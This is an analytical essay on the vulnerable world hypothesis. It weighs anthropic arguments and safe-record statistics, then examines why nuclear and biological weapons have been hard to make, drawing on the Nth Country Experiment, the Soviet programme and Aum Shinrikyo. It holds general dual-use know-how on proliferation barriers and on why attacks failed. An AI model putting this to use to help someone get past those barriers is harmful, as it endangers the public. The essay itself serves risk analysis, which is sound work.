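After 1,000 safe inventions, the chance that the next one is a black ball is about 0.1 per cent. But the chance of at least one black ball is almost exactly half (1,000 ÷ 2,001) among the next 1,000 inventions, and 90 per cent among the next 9,000.

Nobody knows how to count inventions, but the long-run answer depends mainly on the ratio between n and m, and counting every component of a machine separately would raise both. That ratio doesn't determine how many years the next 1,000 inventions would take, because research could speed up a great deal, for instance with the help of AI.

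The assumption about p matters far more. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability that p is exactly zero is itself zero, so the chance of a black ball approaches certainty as m grows, however long the safe record is. Using the formula therefore means assuming from the start that a black ball will turn up if people keep inventing for long enough.

Suppose instead that we start with a 50 per cent probability that there are no black balls, and spread the other 50 per cent evenly over the values of p. After 1,000 safe inventions, the probability that there are any black balls falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the probability of one among the next 1,000 inventions is about 0.05 per cent. The same record therefore supports a risk of 50 per cent or 0.05 per cent, depending on the probabilities we started with.

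Inventions also may not resemble repeated draws with the same odds. We can learn very little about engineered viruses from a thousand improvements to ploughs and looms. If only inventions that manipulate atomic nuclei or genes are relevant, n might be 20 rather than 1,000, and the formula gives a chance of about 4.5 per cent for the next one. The odds could also change over time. Nielsen thinks it made sense to assume a friendly world while humanity was emerging from a primitive state in which even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult. He doubts it still does after the last hundred years of science. If p has been rising, the record makes the future look safer than it is. But better medicine and richer societies could have lowered p, and we can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

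### Whether survivors can trust the record

Any civilization that looks back over its history will find no inventions that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to look. This is true whether the civilization was safe all along or very lucky. The online post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, which goes on to criticize this reasoning, applies it to the Cold War: even if nuclear war had wiped out humanity in 99 per cent of possible worlds, anyone born afterwards would find themselves in one of the others.

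*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural disasters, calculates how large the resulting error might be. In its example, a supervolcano has a 0.5 probability of erupting during a given period, and humanity has a 0.1 probability of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption and 5 have one that people survive. Someone on one of the 55 planets where people are still alive therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of finding a past eruption, although the true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, so eruptions look 5.5 times rarer than they are.

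In general, the factor is (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly extinguish humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply this to Martin Rees and Piet Hut's 1983 argument about the safety of particle colliders, which was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, often with more energy than any collider could produce, without causing a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed anything else. They prefer an estimate by Tegmark and Bostrom based on the fact that the Earth formed fairly late. If such disasters were common, observers would be more likely to find themselves on planets that formed early. That method puts their rate at less than one in a billion per year.

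In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the whole correction is a mistake. He accepts the arithmetic for the 55 surviving planets but says it leaves out the fact that the planet survived, which is important evidence because survival is more likely where eruptions are rare. He finds that the two effects cancel out once we include this evidence, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide if the record is long enough.

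Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains a single eruption, which humanity survived. If the eruption rate is 1 in 2 per period, about 1 in 1,900 planets would have exactly this history, because most would have more eruptions and probably a fatal one. If the rate is 1 in 11, about 1 in 26 planets would have it. The record therefore favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1. It seems to favour the higher rate only if we take survival for granted and then ask why there were so few eruptions.

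Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth's history from a planet with no supervolcanoes. She could have discovered that the Earth was dead, so no one would tell her to ignore its survival as evidence. A human called Jack has the same geological record, and Thomas sees no reason for him to draw a different conclusion just because he couldn't have lived to find a different record.

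A comment on *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another online post, makes the same point with Russian roulette. Suppose someone picks at random between two six-chamber revolvers, one with one bullet and the other with five, pulls the trigger and survives. The chance that they picked the safer gun is now five in six, even though they would not be alive to consider the question if the gun had fired. The commenter claims this only for "the one world case". People still disagree about how to reason when the number of observers depends on chance, and Thomas admits that his full analysis relies on one of the disputed views.

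Even so, Thomas's argument seems stronger. The dispute makes little difference for most black balls, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, which would leave 85 per cent alive to look back on it. Even if we set Q at 0.85 to allow for the people who would have died, and keep P at 0.5, the correction factor is only about 1.09.

Historians have also recorded societies that did not recover. Bostrom finds no human civilization destroyed by its own inventions, but he cites Jared Diamond's account that the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Survivorship bias doesn't hide such cases, because people elsewhere survived to study them. But these cases involve axes and farming, so they provide little evidence about modern weapons.

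Near misses leave evidence too, but people disagree about how to interpret it. Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of war was always very low. Ćirković, writing later on his own, remarks that luck is notoriously hard to prove. The main weakness of the safe record is therefore that most of it concerns technologies much weaker than the ones in dispute, rather than that only survivors can observe it.

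### How cheap destruction could go unnoticed

Nielsen puts less weight on the record and asks what physics and chemistry might allow. He starts with the low price of energy, calculating that a kilotonne's worth of electricity costs $50,000. Some real bombs cost even less per kilotonne. Nielsen cites a Brookings study that put the cost of the B83, an American thermonuclear bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatonnes, at $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including research and testing, or about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. A bomb can cost less than the equivalent electricity because it releases energy already stored in atomic nuclei.

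The price of electricity shows that mass destruction doesn't have to be expensive just because it takes so much energy. It doesn't show that there is a cheap way to release that energy all at once. A day's food for half a million people contains about as much energy as a one-kilotonne bomb, but stored food doesn't release it in an instant. We also can't infer from the price of electricity whether some other process could do without fissile material.

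Even experts can fail to see such a process. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen points out that Leahy was technically competent. He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis and knew the navy's weapons well. But his experience with explosives gave him no reason to expect that two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city if brought together quickly.

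A common reply is that anything so simple would have happened by now if it were possible. People have made this argument about ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. They argue that if water could take such a form, it would have done so by chance over billions of years, and the oceans would be solid.

Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point, but chance explores the possibilities extremely slowly. The number of ways to arrange a group of molecules rises exponentially with the size of the group, so natural processes have tried only an infinitesimal fraction of them in the whole history of the Earth. Similarly, a small protein is a chain of about 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, which allows around 10^130 sequences, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Someone who understands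 the chemistry doesn't have to try them at random. Nielsen does not think a dangerous form of water is likely. But he argues that new weapons usually come from people who know where to look, so the absence of one in nature is weak evidence that it is impossible.

Nielsen recognizes in a footnote that the size of the search also helps the friendly side. He expects that most possible technologies, including many powerful ones, will never be discovered, no matter how much intelligence anyone applies. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, "we will eventually reach it", but that doesn't follow if the urn is practically endless. A recipe for ruin might exist and stay hidden because no line of research leads to it.

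To show that a whole planet could be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it, Nielsen imagines one with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains. A very thin coating of magnesium oxide keeps each grain from reacting. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have little experience of fire and would think a planet-wide one absurd. Then someone learns enough chemistry to combine a little oxygen with an intense spark. The magnesium catches fire and burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which supplies more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sand, consuming everything in its path.

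Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, not detailed calculations. The example also works only if the sand's flammability falls within a rather narrow range. If the sand were too easy to light, lightning or a meteorite would probably have burned the planet long before anyone evolved there, and if it were too hard, no single person could light it. Directed search is dangerous only for things between these extremes. The thought experiment shows that such things could exist, but not how common they are or whether any exist on Earth.

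In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen compares the origin of life and the great oxygenation event, when oxygen first built up in the atmosphere, to "grey goo", the popular name for tiny self-copying machines that spread out of control. In both cases, something that could copy itself transformed the planet. But those changes were extremely slow, so they are poor evidence for a disaster that leaves no time to respond.

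He says nobody today knows of a recipe for ruin. He thinks somebody is likely to discover one eventually if research continues under present institutions, but he doesn't argue for this in detail because he says that would mean conveying an entire culture. He suspects that people's views depend on their training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce astonishing results, while economists have had less reason to expect them. This may explain the disagreement, but it gives someone outside these fields no reason to trust one group's intuitions over the other's.

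### Inventors do not draw blind

Bostrom's urn is also a poor description of how people invent things. Engineers usually know roughly what they want. They build versions that mostly fail and then improve the ones that work. Ćirković argues that even an invention that looks like one genius's inspiration goes through repeated development and testing, and that its makers can explain each step, usually in terms of technologies they already have. Bostrom concedes some of this when he says that the urn must be "highly tubular", because people need some technologies before they can develop others. For example, a society is unlikely to use both jet planes and flint axes.

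If invention works like this, people should often see a danger coming. Szilard thought of the chain reaction almost twelve years before the first nuclear test. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the Los Alamos laboratory, had this investigated. Calculations indicated that it wouldn't happen, and the test in 1945 confirmed this. The written report still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Castle Bravo later showed that bomb scientists could make a serious mistake in this kind of calculation.

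These cases offer limited reassurance, because the warning came largely from the difficulty of the project. Szilard's idea needed years of further discoveries and then a vast industrial effort, which gave governments time to notice. In the "easy nukes" scenario, someone with a battery could have turned the same idea into a weapon right away. A recipe for ruin is simple by definition, so it would tend to come with little warning. Early versions of a technology are often weak, which also gives people time, but this isn't guaranteed, since the first nuclear device anyone set off worked.

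Societies also choose which inventions to keep. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were useful industrial chemicals, under the Montreal Protocol after scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. Dealing with the harm as it appeared worked in this case partly because the damage built up slowly and became visible in time. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Bostrom imagines a world in which they were far more useful to industry and had dramatic but delayed effects on the climate.

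Choosing is harder when the useful and the dangerous inventions are nearly the same. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in a 1955 essay that the two lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Scientists also don't always want to avoid the dangerous ones. The physicist Freeman Dyson spoke of the "glitter" of nuclear weapons, which he found irresistible as a scientist, and Nielsen admits to feeling something similar about the question of whether recipes for ruin exist. Researchers can also find a danger they weren't looking for, as when a group accidentally made mousepox much more lethal.

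A stronger argument for optimism is that defences often come from the same knowledge as threats. The microbiology that can help someone make a pathogen also produces vaccines, and a disease that would have been catastrophic in 1900 might be manageable now. Bostrom's urn metaphor does not include the possibility that drawing a white ball makes the balls still inside less dangerous, although he accepts that a new defence can end a period of vulnerability. He also warns that there may be no such defence against nuclear explosions. Despite his worries, von Neumann thought the most hopeful answer lay in humanity's record of coming through similar tests "after varying amounts of trouble".

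All this weakens the impression that disaster is inevitable. If an urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, somebody must get it in the end only if the urn is finite, the colours never change and nobody can leave a suspicious ball alone. Bostrom's formal definition, which does not mention an urn, begins with the condition that "technological development continues". Ćirković reasonably calls this ambiguous, since development could continue for centuries in directions that never come near a black ball. But he goes too far when he says that Bostrom hardly departs from the metaphor or considers technology policy. Bostrom includes a short section on giving up or slowing down dangerous research, and he himself suggested giving the balls textures.

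### Mapping technologies in advance

Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies before anyone discovers them, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show players which inventions lead to which others. Researchers would work out how technologies depend on one another, mark the branches that threaten civilization, and decide what to do about them. He thinks it makes more sense to guide development early than to wait for a dangerous technology to appear and then try to control everyone who might use it.

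Ćirković compares mapping technology to repairing a car. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic can fix it by knowing what the main groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail, without having memorized every part. Ćirković thinks a map of technology could likewise be useful without being complete. He sees the beginnings of one in "exploratory engineering", which tries to work out which devices are compatible with known physics and could plausibly be built one day. He also points to mathematical methods that rank technologies when the criteria conflict and the information is vague. One group has applied such a method to the aerospace industry.

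He considers the objection that the problem is too complex. If nobody has predicted a technology so far, it is probably only weakly connected to existing knowledge. The worst dangers may also depend on how societies react. His example is an advance in neurotechnology that distorts public debate worldwide, which would be much harder to model than a bomb.

Ćirković replies that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars, Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and von Neumann thought in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković concedes that such examples don't prove mapping is feasible, but he thinks they put the burden of proof on anyone who says it is impossible.

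This reply is weak. Wright and von Neumann were leading experts who misjudged the future of their own fields, which gives reason to doubt that experts could draw the map. The list is also selective, since people mainly remember predictions of impossibility that turned out to be wrong. A government that means to rely on the map for its safety needs some evidence that the map works, whoever has the burden of proof in a philosophical debate. A mechanic has seen many broken cars, but nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by a black ball. Methods for ranking technologies can also only rank the ones somebody has already thought of.

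Another drawback of a good map is that it would show malicious people where to look. Nielsen thinks that merely identifying a recipe for ruin may be almost enough to bring it about, and compares such recipes to demons in folk stories that people can summon by saying their true names. A partial map still seems worthwhile. For example, researchers can already tell that cheaper uranium enrichment would remove a barrier to nuclear weapons, without knowing exactly what the cheapest method would be. Such maps are most reliable for technologies close to existing ones, so they would be least useful for anticipating the surprises that most worry Bostrom and Nielsen.

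### What could settle the question

Complete knowledge of the laws of physics would not be enough to tell whether a recipe would cause catastrophe, because its effects also depend on the world around it. Nielsen notes that immunity can make a deadly pathogen harmless. He also mentions the order in which people invent things. Long-range nuclear missiles would have had different consequences if an effective missile shield had come first. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building regulations. He therefore thinks the hypothesis is about combinations of technologies, and about whether humanity is likely to pass through one in which catastrophe is almost inevitable.

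There may be exceptions, which Nielsen calls dominant recipes for ruin. These would be extremely hard to defend against in any environment, whatever else people had invented. If someone could cheaply create a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that leads to it. Nielsen considers that example implausible and worries more about self-replicating machines or organisms that are easy to make and hard to stop. If no dominant recipes exist, people can in principle make any discovery safe by preparing for it, though they may not know what to prepare for.

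The two hypotheses are also hard to test, though not equally so. One clear example would establish that a black ball exists, but no number of harmless technologies could rule one out. A cheap technology that devastated the world would therefore be strong evidence against a friendly world, while another thousand safe years would only make a friendly world more plausible. Nielsen adds that even a catastrophe wouldn't quite settle the matter, because it wouldn't show that the outcome had been near-inevitable. Evidence from a catastrophe would also come too late to be of much use.

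Safer evidence could still make the vulnerable world hypothesis more or less plausible. It would look stronger if the skill and money needed to cause a given amount of harm kept falling faster than the cost of preventing it, and weaker if threats kept appearing early and defences kept pace. But some of the most relevant evidence may never become public. The most convincing way to show that a recipe for ruin exists would be to describe one, and Nielsen observes that people are wisely reluctant to do that. The lack of a published example is therefore weaker evidence for a friendly world than it seems. Sceptics can still reasonably ask for more than intuition. Nielsen agrees, citing Szilard and Einstein's warning to Roosevelt, which explained which materials would undergo fission and why that could lead to an explosion.

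## Why nuclear and biological weapons have been hard to make

The history of nuclear and biological weapons is firmer evidence than intuition. Governments have spent enormous sums on both, a few private groups have tried to get them, and historians know a good deal about how those efforts went. So far, a few people still can't make either kind of weapon cheaply. How reassuring this is depends on why each has been hard to make.

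An attacker needs all of five things to make and use a nuclear or biological weapon: knowledge, materials, skill, organization and delivery. Knowledge is whatever people can write down, such as the physics of a chain reaction. Materials include equipment as well as ingredients. Skill is the ability to do work that no set of instructions fully describes. Organization means getting people to cooperate for long enough, usually in secret, and to be honest with each other about how the work is going. Delivery means getting the weapon to its victims in a state that still harms them. A weapon can therefore stay out of reach even when four of the five are easy to obtain.

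### Where the Manhattan Project spent its money

The United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the atomic bomb by the end of 1945, or well over $20 billion in 2023 dollars. At its peak in 1944 the project employed some 125,000 people, most of whom never worked on a bomb. According to the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, *The New World* (1962), more than 80 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's scientists designed the weapons, accounted for about 4 per cent.

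The total overstates what a later country would have to pay, because the Americans didn't know which method of producing fissile material would work and built plants for several at once. The small share for Los Alamos could also mislead, because its scientists included some of the best physicists in the world, whom another country could not hire at any salary.

Stolen knowledge seems to have saved less time than people often suppose. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, writes that the Soviet Union would have succeeded within another year or two without the spies.

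### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s American officials were worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of further states would build nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked some young physicists to try to design a bomb without any secret information, to find out how hard it would be for such a country.

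The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the project. It began in the spring of 1964 with two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left the following year. They were asked to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that would help a small country in its foreign relations even if it had only a few. They could use anything in the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions wouldn't reveal whether they were on the right track.

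The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took three, partly because the physicists chose the harder of the two approaches that the United States had used in 1945. They thought it had more potential and found it a more appealing problem. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, commented that a real government might have cared less about an interesting problem and more about quick results, so three years may be longer than the task required.

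Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966 but did not learn whether it would have worked until after they gave their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion. The device was too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or a truck could have carried it.

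Unlike their predecessors at Los Alamos, the physicists knew a bomb was possible. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes the 1945 testimony of General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that "the big secret" was that "the thing went off". No government could have kept that secret after Hiroshima. Dobson and Selden could also draw on twenty years of publications about explosives, reactors and nuclear physics.

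The experiment is good evidence that written knowledge was not the main barrier to a nuclear weapon by the 1960s, but weaker evidence about everything else. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field and the laboratory had selected them for their ability to do independent research. Nobody built the device, so the verdict rests on the judgement of Livermore's experts, and the government has kept their specific conclusions about its practicability secret. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a blog post, points out that designing a weapon on paper is a small task compared with producing the fissile material, making the parts and assembling them without being killed.

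Frank thought that a stolen set of blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that passing on real understanding was much harder. The National Security Archive connects his remark with tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily pass on in writing. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly forget how to make the bomb. The strongest version of that claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that two beginners produced a credible design from library books. The claim could still be true of machining the parts and getting them to work together.

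### Fissile material as a barrier

In one of the few uncensored parts of the Livermore report, C. R. Henry estimates what the small country would have to pay and names plutonium as the major expense. The plants to make it would cost about $60 million, and running them would cost about $10 million a year and take several hundred people. In 2023 dollars, that is very roughly $550 million to build the plants and $90 million a year to run them, for a programme able to build five to ten weapons a year. The design had taken young researchers three years and cost almost nothing by comparison.

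Those sums are small for a state but large for nearly anyone else. A private group would also have to build and run an industrial plant for years without anyone noticing. Selden later said it was "certainly possible" for terrorists to make a nuclear weapon if they were technically capable and had a lot of resources, but he was thinking of groups that had obtained fissile material made by someone else.

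Ted Taylor, one of the most accomplished American bomb designers, was more worried. He told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for someone who already had plutonium. Nielsen, who recounts the conversation, thinks we are fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to produce plutonium and that states control its distribution under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

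Nuclear safeguards take advantage of this. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare what nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declarations against their own measurements and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. If enough material for a bomb goes missing, they hope to find out while other governments still have time to react. Separate security rules and guards are supposed to keep thieves out.

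Controlling fissile material works without inspectors having to know who wants a bomb or watch every physicist in a country, because no one can build a nuclear bomb without it. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium don't occur in nature in usable amounts, relatively few plants can make them, and both give off radiation that instruments can detect. In Bostrom's imaginary world, where a bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery, inspectors would have no rare material to track.

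Safeguards have failed against determined states. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. After the programme was discovered, the agency drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. North Korea expelled its inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Both states still had to spend years making or seeking fissile material, which gave other governments a chance to respond. No private group is known to have got as far as either state. Aum Shinrikyo bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, but never came close to a nuclear weapon.

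### The Soviet programme and the argument from tacit knowledge

Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material. Dangerous organisms exist in nature and in many ordinary laboratories, and they multiply. If materials were the only obstacle, biological weapons would always have been far cheaper than nuclear ones.

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, the largest in history, took decades of work and a large workforce. After signing the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded the programme, much of it through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. At its height the programme is commonly estimated to have employed about 60,000 people, roughly half as many as the Manhattan Project, which took three years. It produced weapons in quantity but also had serious accidents. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of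 Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that bioweapons programmes have rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably, so success depends on specialists who have worked with them for years and can tell when something is going wrong. Written procedures leave out much of what these specialists know. When the Soviet authorities moved production from one site to another, getting it right at the new site took years, even with the documents and experienced people from the old one.

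In her account, secrecy made this worse. Tacit knowledge spreads when people work side by side, compare notes and admit their mistakes. A covert programme prevents the learning it needs by dividing its staff into compartments and discouraging them from talking. An organization that hides from foreign intelligence services or the police therefore progresses more slowly. Soviet managers also had quotas to meet, which gave their staff a reason to report success whether or not they had achieved it.

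Kathleen Vogel argues in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that American analysts assessing the threat of biological weapons concentrate on equipment, materials and published methods because these are easy to list, and neglect the people and working relationships that a laboratory depends on. One of her examples is the false claim, made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that Saddam Hussein had mobile biological weapons factories.

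The Soviet case only partly supports this argument. The Soviet program was expensive partly because the state wanted missiles and an arsenal, which is a much harder goal than causing one outbreak, as a terrorist might want to do. A contagious disease also spreads from person to person, so an attacker needs much less of a delivery system. A small group that tried to make such weapons is better evidence of what small groups can do.

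### Aum Shinrikyo

Chizuo Matsumoto, an acupuncturist who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara, founded Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. He first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The cult seems to have turned to mass violence after the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

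Aum Shinrikyo was very large and rich for a terrorist group. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* gives it about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties and offices in three foreign countries. For *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed officials and experts, most of whom put the worldwide membership between 40,000 and 60,000, mostly in Russia, though the Japanese government had not confirmed such numbers. Estimates of its wealth ran as high as $1.5 billion. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and bought a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union.

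These totals are a poor guide to how much skill the cult could use. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle did most of the important work on the weapons and carried out the attacks themselves. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a doctor.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* from interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row. Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project. Bleek, who worked on its early stages, says that apparently nobody had questioned the leaders in detail about the biological weapons before. The Japanese authorities had been more interested in the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

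The interviews describe a long series of failures. The cult tried seriously to use two biological agents. It produced one of them, or thought it did, in enormous quantities, and in 1990 sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Apparently nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. The cult tried again in 1993, first with the other agent and then with both, and again seems to have harmed no one.

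Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never had an organism that could do what the cult wanted. But he calls the failure overdetermined, because even with the right organism, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, would almost certainly have infected its own members, and would then have spread it too poorly to make many other people sick.

The chemical programme went better. Aum made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people in all and injuring thousands. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that published the study, gives Danzig's explanation: a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The man in charge of the biology was a virologist and didn't have this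 feel for bacteria. The same people had the same money and motives in both programmes, so the comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as this subject is likely to get, and it points to skill as an important difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the report also says that the equipment and materials for the chemical work were easy to buy.

The cult's organization also hurt its efforts. The report's observations, reproduced in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, describe a trade-off like the one Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in state programmes. Keeping the work among the leaders protected the secret but cut the cult off from people who might have known how to do it. The hierarchy gave power and resources to members with poor judgement, and some of them exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The cult also avoided the official collections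 that supply organisms to scientists, presumably because it feared the police could trace an order.

Even slight police pressure disrupted the cult's weapons work. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, though the police didn't know what it was building on the land. On another occasion, police took samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Japan had no law specifically banning the production of poison gas.

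The bibliography *CBRN Annotated Bib* noted that people on both sides of the debate about terrorism and unconventional weapons cite Aum. Sceptics can argue, as Rosenau (2001) does in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, that the cult failed despite impressive resources and dedicated people. Its leader, Asahara, came to suspect that American officials had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Danzig and colleagues emphasise that the cult kept trying, despite accidents and failures, until something worked, and they suggest treating a failed attack as a warning that the group may succeed later.

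Both readings are reasonable, and one strange cult is too little evidence to choose between them. A more careful group might have avoided many of Aum's mistakes. Bleek counts only one other known case in which someone outside a government programme tried to make and spread anthrax, or any other biological agent in a form people would inhale. That case was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent them, one specialist with decades of experience did what a rich organization could not. That fits the argument from tacit knowledge well, but it also means someone who already has the skill may need hardly any money or organization.

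Several prominent American politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looked back on these forecasts, about 25 years after Aum was active, no attack on that scale had taken place. This counts against the view that such weapons were already easy to make in the 1990s, but it doesn't show how hard they will be to make after the methods change.

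### Whether biological skill is becoming cheaper

The methods have been changing quickly. Companies now make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Rob Carlson, a biotechnologist who has tracked the price for many years, found that it fell from around $10 per letter of genetic code at the turn of the century to roughly 10 cents in the late 2010s. At those prices, a 1,000-letter gene went from about $10,000 to about $100.

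Research groups have used synthetic DNA to recreate whole viruses. A team at Stony Brook University announced in 2002 that it had made poliovirus this way. In 2005 American government scientists reconstructed the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic to learn why it was so deadly. A Canadian group later recreated horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. A World Health Organization committee that reviewed the horsepox work concluded that it had not taken exceptional skill or much money or time.

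Vogel studied the polio work and concluded instead that the published method was less simple than it looked, because one part depended on a craft that members of the laboratory had learned from each other over years and that outsiders found hard to repeat. The other two groups were also experts with good equipment who worked in the open. A leading laboratory's abilities are therefore a poor guide to what an amateur could do in the same year, but a better guide to what less expert people may be able to do a decade or two later, because difficult techniques often become routine.

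Cheap DNA is not strong evidence that biological weapons have become easy to make. Aum didn't fail for lack of money, and a hundredfold fall in the price of an ingredient would not have given its members the hands-on skill with bacteria that Danzig says they lacked. Businesses that sell skill pose a more serious challenge to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel's argument. A researcher can now buy ready-made kits for jobs that once took months to learn, send difficult steps to a contract laboratory, or have robots in a remote facility run an experiment. The supplier's staff have the tacit knowledge, so the customer no longer has to acquire it. Some researchers hope, and others fear, that AI will also reduce the need to acquire this knowledge, and trials of AI help in laboratories are meant to measure whether it does.

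Defenders of the tacit-knowledge argument can reply that somebody still has to notice when a kit has failed, and that putting many bought steps together is itself a skill. This seems right, but it concerns how fast the barrier is falling and gives little reason to think the barrier will stay where it was in 1995. The trade-off between getting skill and keeping secrecy may last longer. An attacker who buys skill from a company has to deal with people who can ask questions and keep records, and Aum was afraid even to order a sample. How much this protects against attacks depends on whether suppliers check orders, as some makers of synthetic DNA already do.

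### Thorstad's objection to high estimates

Some writers think that engineered diseases could end humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about 1 in 30 over the next century. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or something comparably permanent, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

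David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks* that nobody has given good enough evidence for numbers like this. To cause extinction, a disease would have to spread almost everywhere and kill nearly everyone it reached, including people in remote places and people who had been warned and were hiding. Humanity has survived every plague in its history. Very few groups have wanted to kill everyone, and the record of biological weapons programmes suggests that those who tried would find it extremely difficult. Thorstad doesn't claim that the risk is zero, but he thinks that a surprising claim needs detailed support and that the published arguments provide little.

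In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median specialist put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1 per cent, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting other events) put it at about 0.01 per cent. These two well-informed groups differ by a factor of a hundred, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either estimate.

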